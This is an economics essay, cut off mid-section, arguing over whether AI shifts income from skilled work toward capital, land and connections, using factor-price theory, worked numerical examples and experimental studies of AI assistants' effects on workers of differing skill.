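# Does AI Shift Workers' Rewards from Skill to Capital, Land and Social Connections?

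## The argument and the economics it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a large part of the analysis, writing and programming that employers have long paid skilled people to do, and economists disagree about who will receive the income this work used to earn. In a consulting firm, for example, a junior analyst builds the financial models, a senior partner knows the clients, a landlord owns the office and a technology company rents out computing power. Once software can build the models for a few dollars, the gains may go to the analyst, who can now finish more projects in a week, but they may equally go to the partner, the landlord, the technology company or the clients. The analyst's talent and diligence do not by themselves determine who gains.

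One argument is that most of the gain from AI will go to people who own or control things AI cannot copy, chiefly capital, land and social connections. Skill would lose much of its market value because everybody could get it cheaply. The economist Andrew Leigh defends part of this view in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026). AI assistants help novices most, so they may narrow the wage gaps between workers, but Leigh thinks society could still become more unequal because automation raises the return to wealth.

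### Why pay follows scarcity

A factor of production is anything producers pay for and use to make goods or services, such as labour, machines or land. Its marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. In a competitive market, the marginal product sets the factor's pay. An employer will not pay a tenth welder more than that welder adds to output, and if the wage is below that amount, another employer can profit by offering more. Since competent welders are interchangeable, the first nine cannot charge more than the tenth, however badly the firm would suffer if all ten left at once.

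The total usefulness of a thing is therefore a poor guide to its price. David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), remarked that nobody pays for air and water where nature supplies them without limit, and that the owner of a steam engine pays nothing for the atmospheric pressure that helps to drive it. Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, writes that water is extremely valuable when scarce, but that its important uses run out quickly as it becomes plentiful.

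The same is true of skill. In *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026) compare crossing guards, whose median annual earnings are $36,370, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both jobs consist of preventing collisions, but far fewer people can direct aircraft than can stop cars. Autor and Thompson say that expertise has economic relevance only if it is scarce and the goal it serves has market value. Effort matters indirectly, because years of hard training keep the number of controllers low. This is one reason long study and high pay so often go together. If a machine came to supply the same service cheaply, controllers' pay would fall even though they had studied just as long.

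New technology changes pay by making some factors of production more plentiful relative to others. A substitute can do the same work as a factor, so it lowers that factor's price. A complement becomes more valuable when the factor it is used with becomes more plentiful, as roadside land did when cars became common.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, work out the two effects together for machines that replace workers perfectly. In their model output Y comes from capital K and labour L, where L is the sum of human and machine work. Doubling both K and L doubles output, and under that assumption wages and returns to capital exactly use up what the economy produces:

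Y = wL + rK

Here w is the wage and r the return on a unit of capital. Now add one small unit of machine labour. Output rises by w, its marginal product, and the new unit itself earns w, so the total income of everybody else stays the same. Its division does not. The wage falls, because labour has become more plentiful, and the return on capital rises, because there is now less capital for each unit of labour. The two changes have to cancel:

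L × (fall in w) = K × (rise in r)

The owners of capital gain what the existing stock of labour loses, without doing anything to earn it. Korinek and Stiglitz add that the same result holds if the complement is land instead of capital, or one kind of labour when machines replace another kind. The equation describes the short run, before anyone has had time to build more of the complement.

Such a windfall is an economic rent, the income a factor earns through its scarcity beyond what is needed to keep it in its present use. The owners in the model would have kept their capital at work for the old return, so the extra return is rent. Competition gradually eliminates rents where people can produce more of the scarce factor, but not where the factor is fixed, meaning that nobody can increase its supply at any price. The standard example of a fixed factor is land.

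### A worked example

Suppose a consulting project sells for $1,000 and well over 200 clients would pay that much. Each project needs one unit of analysis and one unit of client access, meaning a relationship through which a consultant can win the job. There are 100 units of analysis and 200 of access.

Consultants can then complete 100 projects, and half of the access goes unused. Another unit of analysis would allow one more project, while more access would add nothing because no analyst is free to serve the client. People with access therefore bid against each other for analysts until the analysts receive the entire $1,000 and the people with access receive nothing, even though no project could happen without access.

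AI then starts supplying analysis at $50 a unit, in any quantity. All 200 units of access are now used, and clients are in short supply instead of analysis. Of the $1,000 paid for each project, $50 goes to analysis and $950 to access. Total receipts have doubled from $100,000 to $200,000, but the payment for analysis has dropped from $100,000 to $10,000, some or all of which goes to the AI supplier.

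| Situation | Projects | Price | Analysis earns | Access earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of analysis, 200 of access | 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| AI analysis at $50 without limit, 200 units of access | 200 | $1,000 | $50 | $950 |
| AI analysis at $50, anyone can build access freely | As many as clients want | Towards $50 | $50 | Towards $0 |

An analyst who works twice as fast as her colleagues used to earn $2,000 while they earned $1,000. Now she earns $100 while they earn $50. She still earns twice as much, so a percentage comparison of fast and slow analysts would show no change, but the reward for being fast has fallen from $1,000 to $50.

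The extreme figures come from assuming that analysis and access cannot replace each other at all. In economic terms, their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one factor replaces another, is zero. If a firm could win clients by writing better reports, both factors would earn something before and after AI arrived, and the shift in earnings between them would be smaller.

The last row of the table matters most for the argument. Access earns $950 only as long as rivals cannot create more of it. Suppose clients start finding consultants through an open online marketplace, so that anyone can build access at almost no cost. New firms enter because they make money at any price above $50, and competition pushes the price down towards that level. A client who would have paid $1,000 keeps nearly $950. The owners of the old relationships and the analysts get almost nothing, except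 when they buy consulting themselves. In Ricardo's similar account of machinery, the first user makes great profits until competition brings the price down to the cost of production, after which the capitalist shares in the gain only "as a consumer". Korinek and Stiglitz point out that lower prices disproportionately benefit people who already have money to spend.

The $50 price also assumes that several AI suppliers compete. If only one company had a system able to do the analysis, it could charge much more and take a large part of the $950. Leigh has this danger in mind when he compares the owners of the leading AI models to toll-road operators.

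### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Markets reward scarcity, and they reward ability or effort only as far as these are scarce.
2. AI makes skilled cognitive work abundant.
3. The value that skill loses moves to its scarce complements.
4. Those complements are mainly capital, land and connections, and not other human abilities.
5. People hold capital, land and connections more unequally than they hold skill, and owe them less to merit.

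The premise about scarcity is close to textbook economics, but bargaining, custom and law also shape pay, and Korinek and Stiglitz refer to ample evidence that labour markets are far from perfectly competitive. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, followed 303 occupations in the United States from 1980 to 2018 and estimated how much specialised knowledge their tasks required. Wages rose by 18% where that requirement rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between occupations), and declined in proportion where it fell. This fits the scarcity premise well, since fewer people qualify for work that requires more specialised knowledge.

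Experiments that give AI to some workers and withhold it from others can test whether AI makes skilled work abundant. If the weakest workers gain most, AI is making skilled work more abundant. If the best workers gain most, AI complements skill and premise 2 of the argument fails. Freelance markets give an early sign. François Candelon, Paul-Louis Andres and Augustin Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, cite a study of more than three million postings on a freelancing platform, in which demand for translation into Western European languages dropped by about 30% within months of ChatGPT's arrival. They attribute the drop to abundance, since the translators' work had not become worse.

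The relevant figures for premise 3 are the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits), company profits, land prices and consumer prices. A falling labour share together with rising profits or rents would support the premise. If consumer prices fell while profits and rents stayed flat, buyers would have gained what skilled workers lost, as in the last row of the table.

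The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest to doubt. Candelon and colleagues accept that value moves to whoever controls the bottleneck, and their examples include grid connections, gas turbines and computing power. But they also name judgement, the assurance that a person stands behind a piece of work, and the experience of being at a live concert, all of which people supply by working. Wages in occupations that depend on trust, care or personal presence are direct evidence on whether such abilities stay scarce. For social connections, the useful evidence would be whether employers rely more on referrals once every applicant can send a polished letter.

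Researchers can test the first half of premise 5 by using wealth surveys to compare how unequally assets and earnings are distributed. They usually measure this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The second half, about merit, is harder to settle because what people deserve is ultimately a moral question, though studies of inheritance and family background can inform it.

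*When AI Levels the Playing Field*, by Xupeng Chen and Shuchen Meng (2026), is the closest academic statement of the whole chain. In their model, AI adds the same amount to everyone's output regardless of ability. Differences in skill then count for less, and value shifts to proprietary data, computing infrastructure, distribution networks and firms' organisational routines, all of which are far more concentrated than human skills. Inequality can rise or fall, depending on whether AI is proprietary or a commodity that anyone can buy, how far firms share their profits with employees, and how concentrated these assets are. Chen and Meng present this as a mechanism and say they have no verdict on which way inequality will go. Their list of assets also differs from the one in premise 4 in that most of them belong to companies.

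### Owners and workers, prices and incomes, partial and full automation

Many people are both workers and owners. Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, calls a two-class model of the economy much too simplistic, since neither workers nor capitalists are a homogeneous class. Henry George argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that rent, in the economic sense, exists even where the same person owns and uses the land, because part of that person's income is what the land would fetch from a tenant. In the consulting example, an analyst with no clients goes from earning $1,000 a project to earning $50, while somebody who has a client and does no analysis goes from nothing to $950. An analyst who has her own client earns $1,000 both before and after, though nearly all of it is now a return on the relationship. How AI affects a household depends on its mix of wages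 and assets, so the effect differs between a worker with a pension fund and a house, a worker with neither, and an owner who does not work and has no wage to lose.

A lower price for skill also need not mean a lower real income, which is what a person's earnings can buy. If an analyst's pay halves while the prices she faces fall by 60%, she can buy a quarter more than before. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a case in which people can build more capital as fast as machine labour multiplies. Capital then does not become relatively scarce, and the wage can stay the same, leaving workers no poorer. The labour share of income still falls towards zero and owners grow far richer, because machines do a growing fraction of the work and the pay for it goes to the machines' owners.

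Workers fare worse when production depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources. As machines multiply, they compete with people for these resources, real wages fall, and the resources' owners "absorb all the rents". Even if production needs no land, workers need it for housing, and they can end up worse off on an unchanged wage if richer people bid up the price of living near a city centre. The effect on workers therefore depends heavily on what households spend their money on. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that information, design and analysis will become very cheap while land, energy, physical resources and human time remain limited. Most families spend much more of their budget on rent than on analysis.

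The outcome depends most on how much AI automates. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates three cases in order of rising capability. In the first, people use AI as a tool. In the second, AI does some tasks on its own while others still need people. In the third, AI can replace people in every essential task. The third case comes close to full automation, the hypothetical state in which machines can do every task that people are paid for.

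Partial automation can raise the price of skill. Autor and Thompson's best example is a pair of office jobs that computers transformed over the past 40 years. Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with the harder work of reconciling accounts. Fewer people could do the job, so employment fell by 32% and wages rose by 39%. For inventory clerks, scanners and tracking systems removed the difficult part of the job. Many more people could do what was left, so employment grew by 175% and wages fell by 13%. Under partial automation, then, the scarce complement may be another human skill, which premise 4 denies.

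Under full automation no such skill remains, apart from work that buyers specifically want a human to do. Autor and Thompson also consider this scenario, in which beachfront property in Monterey, exclusive experiences and social status would still be scarce, but labour would not be, and most people would have nothing to sell. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* finds reason for optimism in the gap between partial and full automation. It argues that capital captures all the gains only if machines become perfect substitutes for people. An observer in 1800 who foresaw mechanisation would have expected capital to take an enormous share of the economy, but wages rose too. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because nineteenth-century machines left whole fields of work that only people could do, and it is disputed whether AI will do the same.

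### From Ricardo to Laine

The worry is two centuries old. Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefited every class by making goods cheaper. According to *The Machinery Question*, an encyclopedia entry on the debate that followed, he withdrew that opinion as far as it concerned labourers in a chapter added to the third edition of his *Principles* in 1821. His example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on employing labour and one year sets half his men to build a machine worth £7,500. His profit stays at £2,000, but after he has consumed it, only £5,500 remains for employing people the following year, and the men whom the other £7,500 supported lose their work. Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought inventions usually arrive gradually, that savings out of higher net income would in time restore the demand for labour, and that a country which rejected machines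 would drive its capital abroad.

Ricardo also supplied the theory of rent on which George built. George argued that every labour-saving invention lets people produce more wealth, which raises demand for land, so landowners collect the gains. *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, a chapter of *Progress and Poverty*, considers the extreme case in which machines do away with the need for labour altogether. Wages and interest would then both be nothing, and "rent would take everything", so owners of capital would lose along with workers. George also differed from Ricardo on who ends up with the gains under competition. He allowed that a patent or a railway monopoly could hold on to the gains from an improvement, but he observed that when a railway cuts its charges, land values rise to match. By that reasoning, the clients in the consulting example would not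 keep their $950 for long, because their landlords would raise the rent. That conclusion requires land to be the only thing in short supply, which is a strong assumption.

Korinek and Stiglitz restated the land argument in 2017 with machine labour in place of the steam plough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, arrived at a similar picture in *Machine intelligence and capital*, where value in a world of human-level machines sits in machines, land, natural resources and ideas. The version that much of the recent debate takes as its starting point is an essay of 28 December 2024 by Rudolf Laine, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which he published under the name L Rudolf L. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work.)

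Laine starts from the claim that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money today. Outstanding people are rare, people with money often cannot recognise them, and many of the best care more about their work than about an offer. AI that can replace labour removes each of these obstacles, chiefly because software can be copied. Anyone who can afford the computers can have a copy of the star researcher, and competition among the copies pushes down the price of talent. Capital becomes a general substitute for labour, and Laine fears that people without capital will lose their main way of rising in the world.

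He has since complained that many readers took the essay to be mainly about inequality between people. His chief concern was that states and companies which no longer need human work lose a reason to care about human beings. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Laine, 2025) develops this theme further. He did not predict poverty, since a government could pay everyone an income out of the wealth that AI creates. He mentions social connections in the essay only in passing, when he remarks that AI employees will reduce the demand for human subject knowledge and raise the rewards for winning political games inside an organisation.

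## Whether AI replaces, levels or magnifies skill

Laine's essay is about software that takes over a skilled person's whole job, but most of the evidence on AI at work comes from people who keep their jobs and use AI for part of the work. In their case, Premise 2, that AI makes skilled cognitive work abundant, fails if the best workers get the most out of AI.

### Adding, multiplying and replacing

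Suppose two workers do the same task, and the stronger produces 100 units a week and the weaker 50. If AI adds 100 units to each worker's output, they produce 200 and 150, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.33. If AI doubles each worker's output, the ratio stays at 2 and the difference grows from 50 units to 100. AI can also combine the two effects.

| What AI does | Stronger worker | Weaker worker | Ratio | Difference |
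|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| Adds 100 to each | 200 | 150 | 1.33 | 50 |
| Doubles each | 200 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Multiplies each by 1.5, then adds 100 | 250 | 175 | 1.43 | 75 |

In the last row, the ratio falls but the difference grows, so two researchers could disagree about whether AI had levelled the same pair. Some of the studies below report percentage gains, which show what happened to the ratio, while others report gaps in standard deviations, which show what happened to the difference.

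Chen and Meng built their model of March 2026, *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, on the adding case. A worker's output y is

y = φh + αA

where h is the worker's ability, φ is what a unit of ability contributes, A is the capability of the AI and α is what a unit of that capability contributes. Everybody receives the same αA. The spread of output relative to its average, which statisticians call the coefficient of variation (CV), is then

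CV = φs / (φm + αA)

with m the average ability and s its standard deviation. Better AI raises the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. For the pair above, the CV drops from 25/75 to 25/175, or from a third to a seventh. Chen and Meng put AI's contribution at about 53% of what an average worker produces unaided, which cuts the spread by 34.5%. They chose the figure to match earlier experiments, so it adds no independent evidence of levelling.

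AI can level workers' output even when it also multiplies skill. This happens when the stronger worker's gain, divided by the weaker worker's, is below the original ratio of their outputs. If the two workers originally produce 100 and 50 units, AI narrows the ratio if the stronger worker gains fewer than twice as many units as the weaker one.

Chen and Meng offered the model to describe a mechanism, not to settle the question. In November 2026 they replaced it, under the same arXiv entry, with a different paper about employment data, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

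In the replacing case, AI produces 300 units a week by itself, and neither worker can improve on the result. If the machine costs $30 a week to run, each unit costs 10 cents, so no employer will pay the stronger worker more than $10 a week or the weaker one more than $5. The machine's running cost now determines both wages. If it drops to $3 a week, both workers lose 90% of their pay, though they are no worse at the task.

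This requires AI to match people in everything the employer is paying for. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that hire people and rent machines, both with several capabilities, including competence at tasks and the ability to coordinate others. A worker with exactly the AI's capabilities is worth the rent of one machine. Someone who is less competent than the AI but better at coordinating can earn more than that, and so can someone with the opposite strengths, because firms differ in what they need. As the AI in the model grows more competent, human coordinators move from human teams to AI teams, because their coordination adds more when the workforce is more productive.

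AI therefore replaces single tasks well before it replaces whole jobs. Meng and Chen disclose that they used AI coding tools to draft text, write analysis code and search the literature for their November paper. They remained responsible for the analysis and the choice of sources.

### The early experiments

The belief that AI levels skill rests largely on a few studies of early chatbots. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 customer-support agents for a business software company. The company's AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during live chats, which agents could edit or ignore. Because the company introduced it gradually, the economists could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

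Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations declined a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

This is more levelling than the adding formula predicts, since under that formula the best agents gain as many extra units as the worst. A likely explanation is that the suggestions reproduced what the best agents already knew, and the weaker agents' chats did start to resemble those of the stronger agents. If that is right, the company had found a way to copy its best employees' skill and give it to everyone else, which is close to what premise 2 claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also noticed that top agents followed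 the suggestions more and more, even though the quality of their work suffered. They worry that later versions of the tool will have fewer good original answers to learn from.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise the other well-known early trials. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals. Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and reduced the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations, and people who started out weaker gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the AI's range, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and improved the quality of their work by more than 40%. Those in the bottom half improved by about 43%,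 against 17% for the top half. If a top-half worker started at 100 and a bottom-half worker at 50, these gains would take them to 117 and 71.5, reducing the ratio between them from 2 to about 1.6. On tasks outside the AI's range, using it could make the consultants' work worse.

Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. A coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, and less experienced developers gained more.

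### Stronger models and harder work

Most of these studies compared people within one occupation, whom employers had already selected for being able to do the job, and Noy and Zhang's professionals all had a college education. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with different amounts of schooling. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, and asked each to answer an email from an imaginary boss by using several documents to identify a business's problem and propose a remedy. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Participants could earn up to about $18 in supermarket vouchers for good answers.

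The more educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, about a quarter as much. Both groups improved a great deal with AI, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834. In the chat logs, more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work somewhat better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

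Participants who leaned heavily on the assistant did well on the task even when they put in little effort. For them the exercise had moved from the adding case towards the replacing case, and an employer reading their emails would have learned little about them. Everyone then answered further questions, without AI, about the same business problem. Among the less educated participants, those who had used AI on the task scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but 0.200 lower than the more educated AI users.

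Other recent work also finds that strong performers gain least. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports signs that AI can disrupt top agents' routines. The review *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that software that writes up medical consultations mostly saves time for physicians who were slow at documentation.

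But Cruces and colleagues list several results in the other direction. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) studied more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains were concentrated among experienced ones, with little sign of benefit for those early in their careers. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. It had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but it helped those who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. Roldan (2024) found that AI helped the better speakers most in a university debating competition.

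The entrepreneurs had to decide what to ask, and then whether the advice suited their business. A customer-support agent has much less to decide, because the customer asks the question and the tool suggests a reply. This difference probably explains part of the disagreement. Novices tend to gain most where the assistant can supply something close to a finished answer, but the evidence doesn't show the same pattern where people must set the problem themselves and judge the response.

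Judging AI's answers may be a skill of its own. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject, some with ordinary materials and some with a language model. Those who benefited from the model tended to be good at getting useful answers out of it, filtering them and checking them. University grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who benefited. People with little of this skill gained little or even did worse. Results became more equal when participants were given concept maps to structure the work, so some of the advantage may disappear once firms standardise how employees use AI.

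The evidence is less settled for agentic work, which runs over many steps and several tools. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers who earned $15 for each acceptable task and another $15 if the work was very good. AI increased their earnings by $1.58 a minute on non-agentic tasks and by $0.34 on agentic ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment used models available in 2025, and this result compares types of task, so it doesn't show which workers would gain from a better agent.

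*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses a model to explain how both sets of findings can be right. Suppose a report takes both writing and judgement, and can be no better than the weaker of the two. The stronger worker scores 100 at writing and 200 at judgement, and the weaker worker scores 50 and 80. AI can only do the writing, and each worker uses it if it writes better than they do.

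| AI's writing score | Stronger worker's report | Weaker worker's report | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 70 | 100 | 70 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 200 | 80 | 2.5 |

At first AI helps only the weaker worker, and the ratio falls. Once AI writes better than both, writing no longer holds the stronger worker back, but poor judgement keeps the weaker one at 80, so the ratio ends up higher than it began. (These numbers are illustrative, and in the model, one skill can partly make up for the other.) An experiment with an early chatbot could therefore find levelling, while one with a later chatbot could find that AI magnifies differences in skill, even with the same workers doing the same job. If AI also surpassed both workers at judgement, their reports would be equally good, but only because AI had replaced their skills.

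The same model is a reason for caution in generalizing from experiments inside firms. Companies often employ a poor writer because the person is good at something else. AI that writes will help such an employee a great deal, more than it would help a typical poor writer in the population.

AI's long-term effects on skill are less certain than its immediate effects. When the customer-support tool broke down, agents who had used it remained more productive than before they had it, so they had learned something. But Cruces and colleagues cite three other studies in which people who relied on AI to avoid effort later did worse without it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that if workers differ in how well they use AI, they can eventually split into high-skill and low-skill groups.

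### Easy tasks, hard tasks and who qualifies

An experiment keeps the same people in the job, but in a labour market, a job that becomes easier attracts new applicants and one that becomes harder excludes some people. Autor and Thompson's theory centres on this effect. It assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, and that the same person has to do all the tasks in a job because splitting them up would be impractical.

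A tax adviser, for instance, sorts a client's receipts and applies tax law. If software sorts the receipts, only the legal work remains. Each adviser can then serve more clients, but only people who know the law can do the job, so pay rises and employment falls. If software applies the law instead, and the adviser collects documents and reassures clients, many more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls. Software automates part of the job in both cases, so counting automated tasks would not show which way pay and employment will move.

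Autor and Thompson tested this by comparing official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018. They rated each task's difficulty by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. They found that expertise and pay were linked, and that employment moved in the opposite direction to pay. Relative to other occupations, employment grew in those that lost hard tasks and fell in those that lost easy ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment falling in occupations that lost tasks, whatever the tasks' difficulty. Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerks' jobs may instead have declined because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping and computers let fewer people supply it.

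If generative AI mainly does the hard parts of professional jobs, professionals can expect their pay to fall, as inventory clerks' pay did when more people became able to do that job. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) offer some evidence that AI has begun to simplify work. They used language models to estimate how far AI lowers the skill each task requires, and compared the estimates with the wording of American job advertisements. Until 2022, advertisements for the occupations that AI should simplify most showed no unusual trend. After that, their language became less and less specialised, and by early 2026 the difference had reached 0.4 standard deviations. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI on the work, but employers may also have started writing advertisements with AI, which could change the wording without changing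 the job.

Althoff and Reichardt, who work at Stanford and at the Barcelona research centre CREi, put this simplification into a model of the whole labour market alongside two more familiar effects. AI can augment workers, making everybody faster at a task, or automate the task entirely. When it simplifies a task, it lowers the skill level r that the task requires. A worker with skill h below r loses productivity by the factor

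exp(−η(r − h)²)

and a worker with enough skill loses nothing. From the careers of Americans whom a long-running survey has followed since 1979, they estimate η at 0.044, with skill on a scale from 1 to 7. Somebody one step short is about 4% less productive, and somebody three steps short about 33% less. If AI then makes the task one step easier, the first worker gains about 4.5%, the second about 25%, and a fully qualified worker nothing.

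In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile (higher than what 90% of workers earn) to pay at the 10th falls by 24%, compared with 13% in the slow scenario and 33% in the rapid one. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep more of theirs. Degrees in law, philosophy and political science lose value relative to engineering degrees. Workers also learn less on the job, because people build skill by doing things that are somewhat too hard for them.

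These results depend on who uses AI. Low-skilled workers have so far adopted it more slowly. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting it, the percentile ratio falls by 15% instead of 24%, and the gain in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. The model also assumes perfect competition for labour and uses language models' own estimates of AI's abilities. Those estimates agree fairly well with human ratings, but nobody knows yet whether either set is right about the rapid scenario.

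### The return to education

The skill premium is how much more skilled workers earn than others, and economists usually measure it by comparing workers with and without a college degree. Its response to AI depends partly on how readily the economy can use more skilled work in place of other work. Let S be the amount of skilled work done, by people and machines together, and U the amount of other work. In the formula economists most often use, the relative price of skilled work is

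price of S / price of U = c × (S/U)^(−1/σ)

where c is a constant and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. More skilled work always lowers its price. With σ above 1, buyers switch to it readily, the price falls less than the quantity rises, and skilled work takes a larger share of income. With σ below 1 the price falls faster than the quantity rises and the share shrinks.

Suppose AI quadruples the amount of skilled work. The table gives the effects relative to other workers' pay.

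| | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of skilled work | falls to 1/2 | falls to 1/16 |
| Pay if AI makes each skilled worker four times as productive | doubles | falls to 1/4 |
| Pay if machines do the extra work and workers produce what they did before | falls to 1/2 | falls to 1/16 |

A graduate whom AI makes more productive therefore gains if the two kinds of work are substitutes and loses if they are complements. A graduate whom AI only competes with loses either way. Chen and Meng write in their March paper that the return to skills a machine can codify declines only if the elasticity exceeds 1, which is hard to reconcile with this formula. Their estimate of the elasticity, 1.17 with a standard error of 1.64, is too imprecise to show whether it is above or below 1.

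In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate a different elasticity more precisely. They treat AI as a kind of capital that firms combine with a bundle of college-educated labour and equipment. The estimated elasticity between AI and that bundle is 0.89, so the two are complements, and more AI makes the bundle more valuable. In their model, halving the price of AI raises the wage premium for college-educated workers from 82% to 85%.

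That is the best aggregate evidence that AI magnifies skill, but it is weaker than it first appears. Luduvice and Pinheiro needed a long series, so they used investment in computers and peripherals as a stand-in for AI. The part of the data specific to AI begins in 2013, so most of it predates ChatGPT and describes machines that graduates operated. They also assume that AI works only with college-educated labour, so they could not have found that it helps other workers more. Under that assumption, and with other inputs unchanged, extra AI raises the premium whenever it substitutes less easily for graduates and their equipment than low-skilled labour does. They put the elasticity of substitution for low-skilled labour at about 2.7, so even an AI that was a moderately good substitute, with an elasticity of 1.5, would have raised the premium.

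Some of Luduvice and Pinheiro's experiments reduce graduates' advantage. When they double the weight of AI in production, as if firms had reorganised to rely on it more, the graduate premium falls from 82% to 73%. If AI also becomes cheaper, the premium is 78%. In this model, AI adoption raises the premium when firms buy cheaper AI for their analysts, but lowers it when they reorganise to need analysts less.

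Models in which AI competes with cognitive workers predict a lower skill premium. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) assume that AI lowers cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay, and ask what taxes would be best if office workers began to consider manual jobs. They cite European evidence for this assumption but do not test it.

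*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) sorts workers by what they do instead of by education. AI can replace some of them, such as translators, routine programmers and customer-service staff. Their wages cannot exceed the price of AI that does the same work, so they fall as AI improves, even while the economy grows. Pay for people who build AI, such as machine-learning engineers, rises faster than national income. Pay for doctors, teachers and others who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to produce it keeps pace with national income. A routine programmer and a machine-learning engineer may hold the same degree, so the average premium for that degree would hide the fall in one's pay and the rise in the other's.

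The Cleveland estimate and the simplification model could both be accurate, but for different periods. For decades, computers made graduates more valuable because they took over calculation and filing and left the analysis to people. If AI takes over the analysis, that history is a poor guide to its effects, and the results from Argentina deserve more weight. However, those results come from a single short task, and the graduate wage premium depends on all the work graduates do.

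### From output to pay

Even when AI strongly levels skill within a task, we can infer little about wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay, hiring or the company's demand for labour, and they point out that the company might respond by employing more novices or by trying to do without support agents altogether. If a novice resolves 30% more issues an hour for the same hourly wage, the employer gains, or customers do if competition lowers prices.

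AI's effect on pay also depends on demand and on who else can now do the task. Suppose clients spend $1,500 a week on the work of the two people who produced 100 and 50 units. At $10 a unit, the stronger worker earns $1,000 and the weaker $500. Free AI then adds 100 units to each worker's output, but clients still spend $1,500. The price falls to $4.29 a unit, so the weaker worker's pay rises to $643 and the stronger worker's falls to $857.

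The weaker worker's gain from levelling disappears if AI also allows a third person, who could not do the task before, to produce 100 units. The price per unit falls to $3.33. The newcomer earns $333, the stronger worker earns $667, and the weaker worker earns the original $500 despite producing three times as much. Any further entrant would push the weaker worker's earnings below $500. With three people in the market, clients would have to spend $2,250, 50% more than before, for the stronger worker to earn $1,000 again.

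## Capital, and the workers who own some

If AI makes skilled work cheap, the clients who buy it may gain, but proponents of this argument expect much of the benefit to go to people who own capital. Capital means the machines, buildings, computers and software that people use in production, and a share in a company is a claim on some of it. For about two centuries the growth of capital has mostly raised wages, because somebody had to operate the new machines. Economists disagree about whether this will continue once machines can operate themselves. How workers fare also depends heavily on how many of the machines they own.

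### When more capital raises wages

A person with two hands can make little use of a third hammer. As hammers multiply, each one earns less for its owner, while people who can swing a hammer become more valuable. A robot that swings its own hammer doesn't need anybody's hands, so more robots need not make workers scarcer. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where an economy lies between these cases. The formula for the relative price of skilled work applies to capital and labour too. Multiplying relative price by relative quantity gives the ratio of capital income to labour income:

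rK / wL = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, r the return on a unit of capital, w the wage and c a constant.

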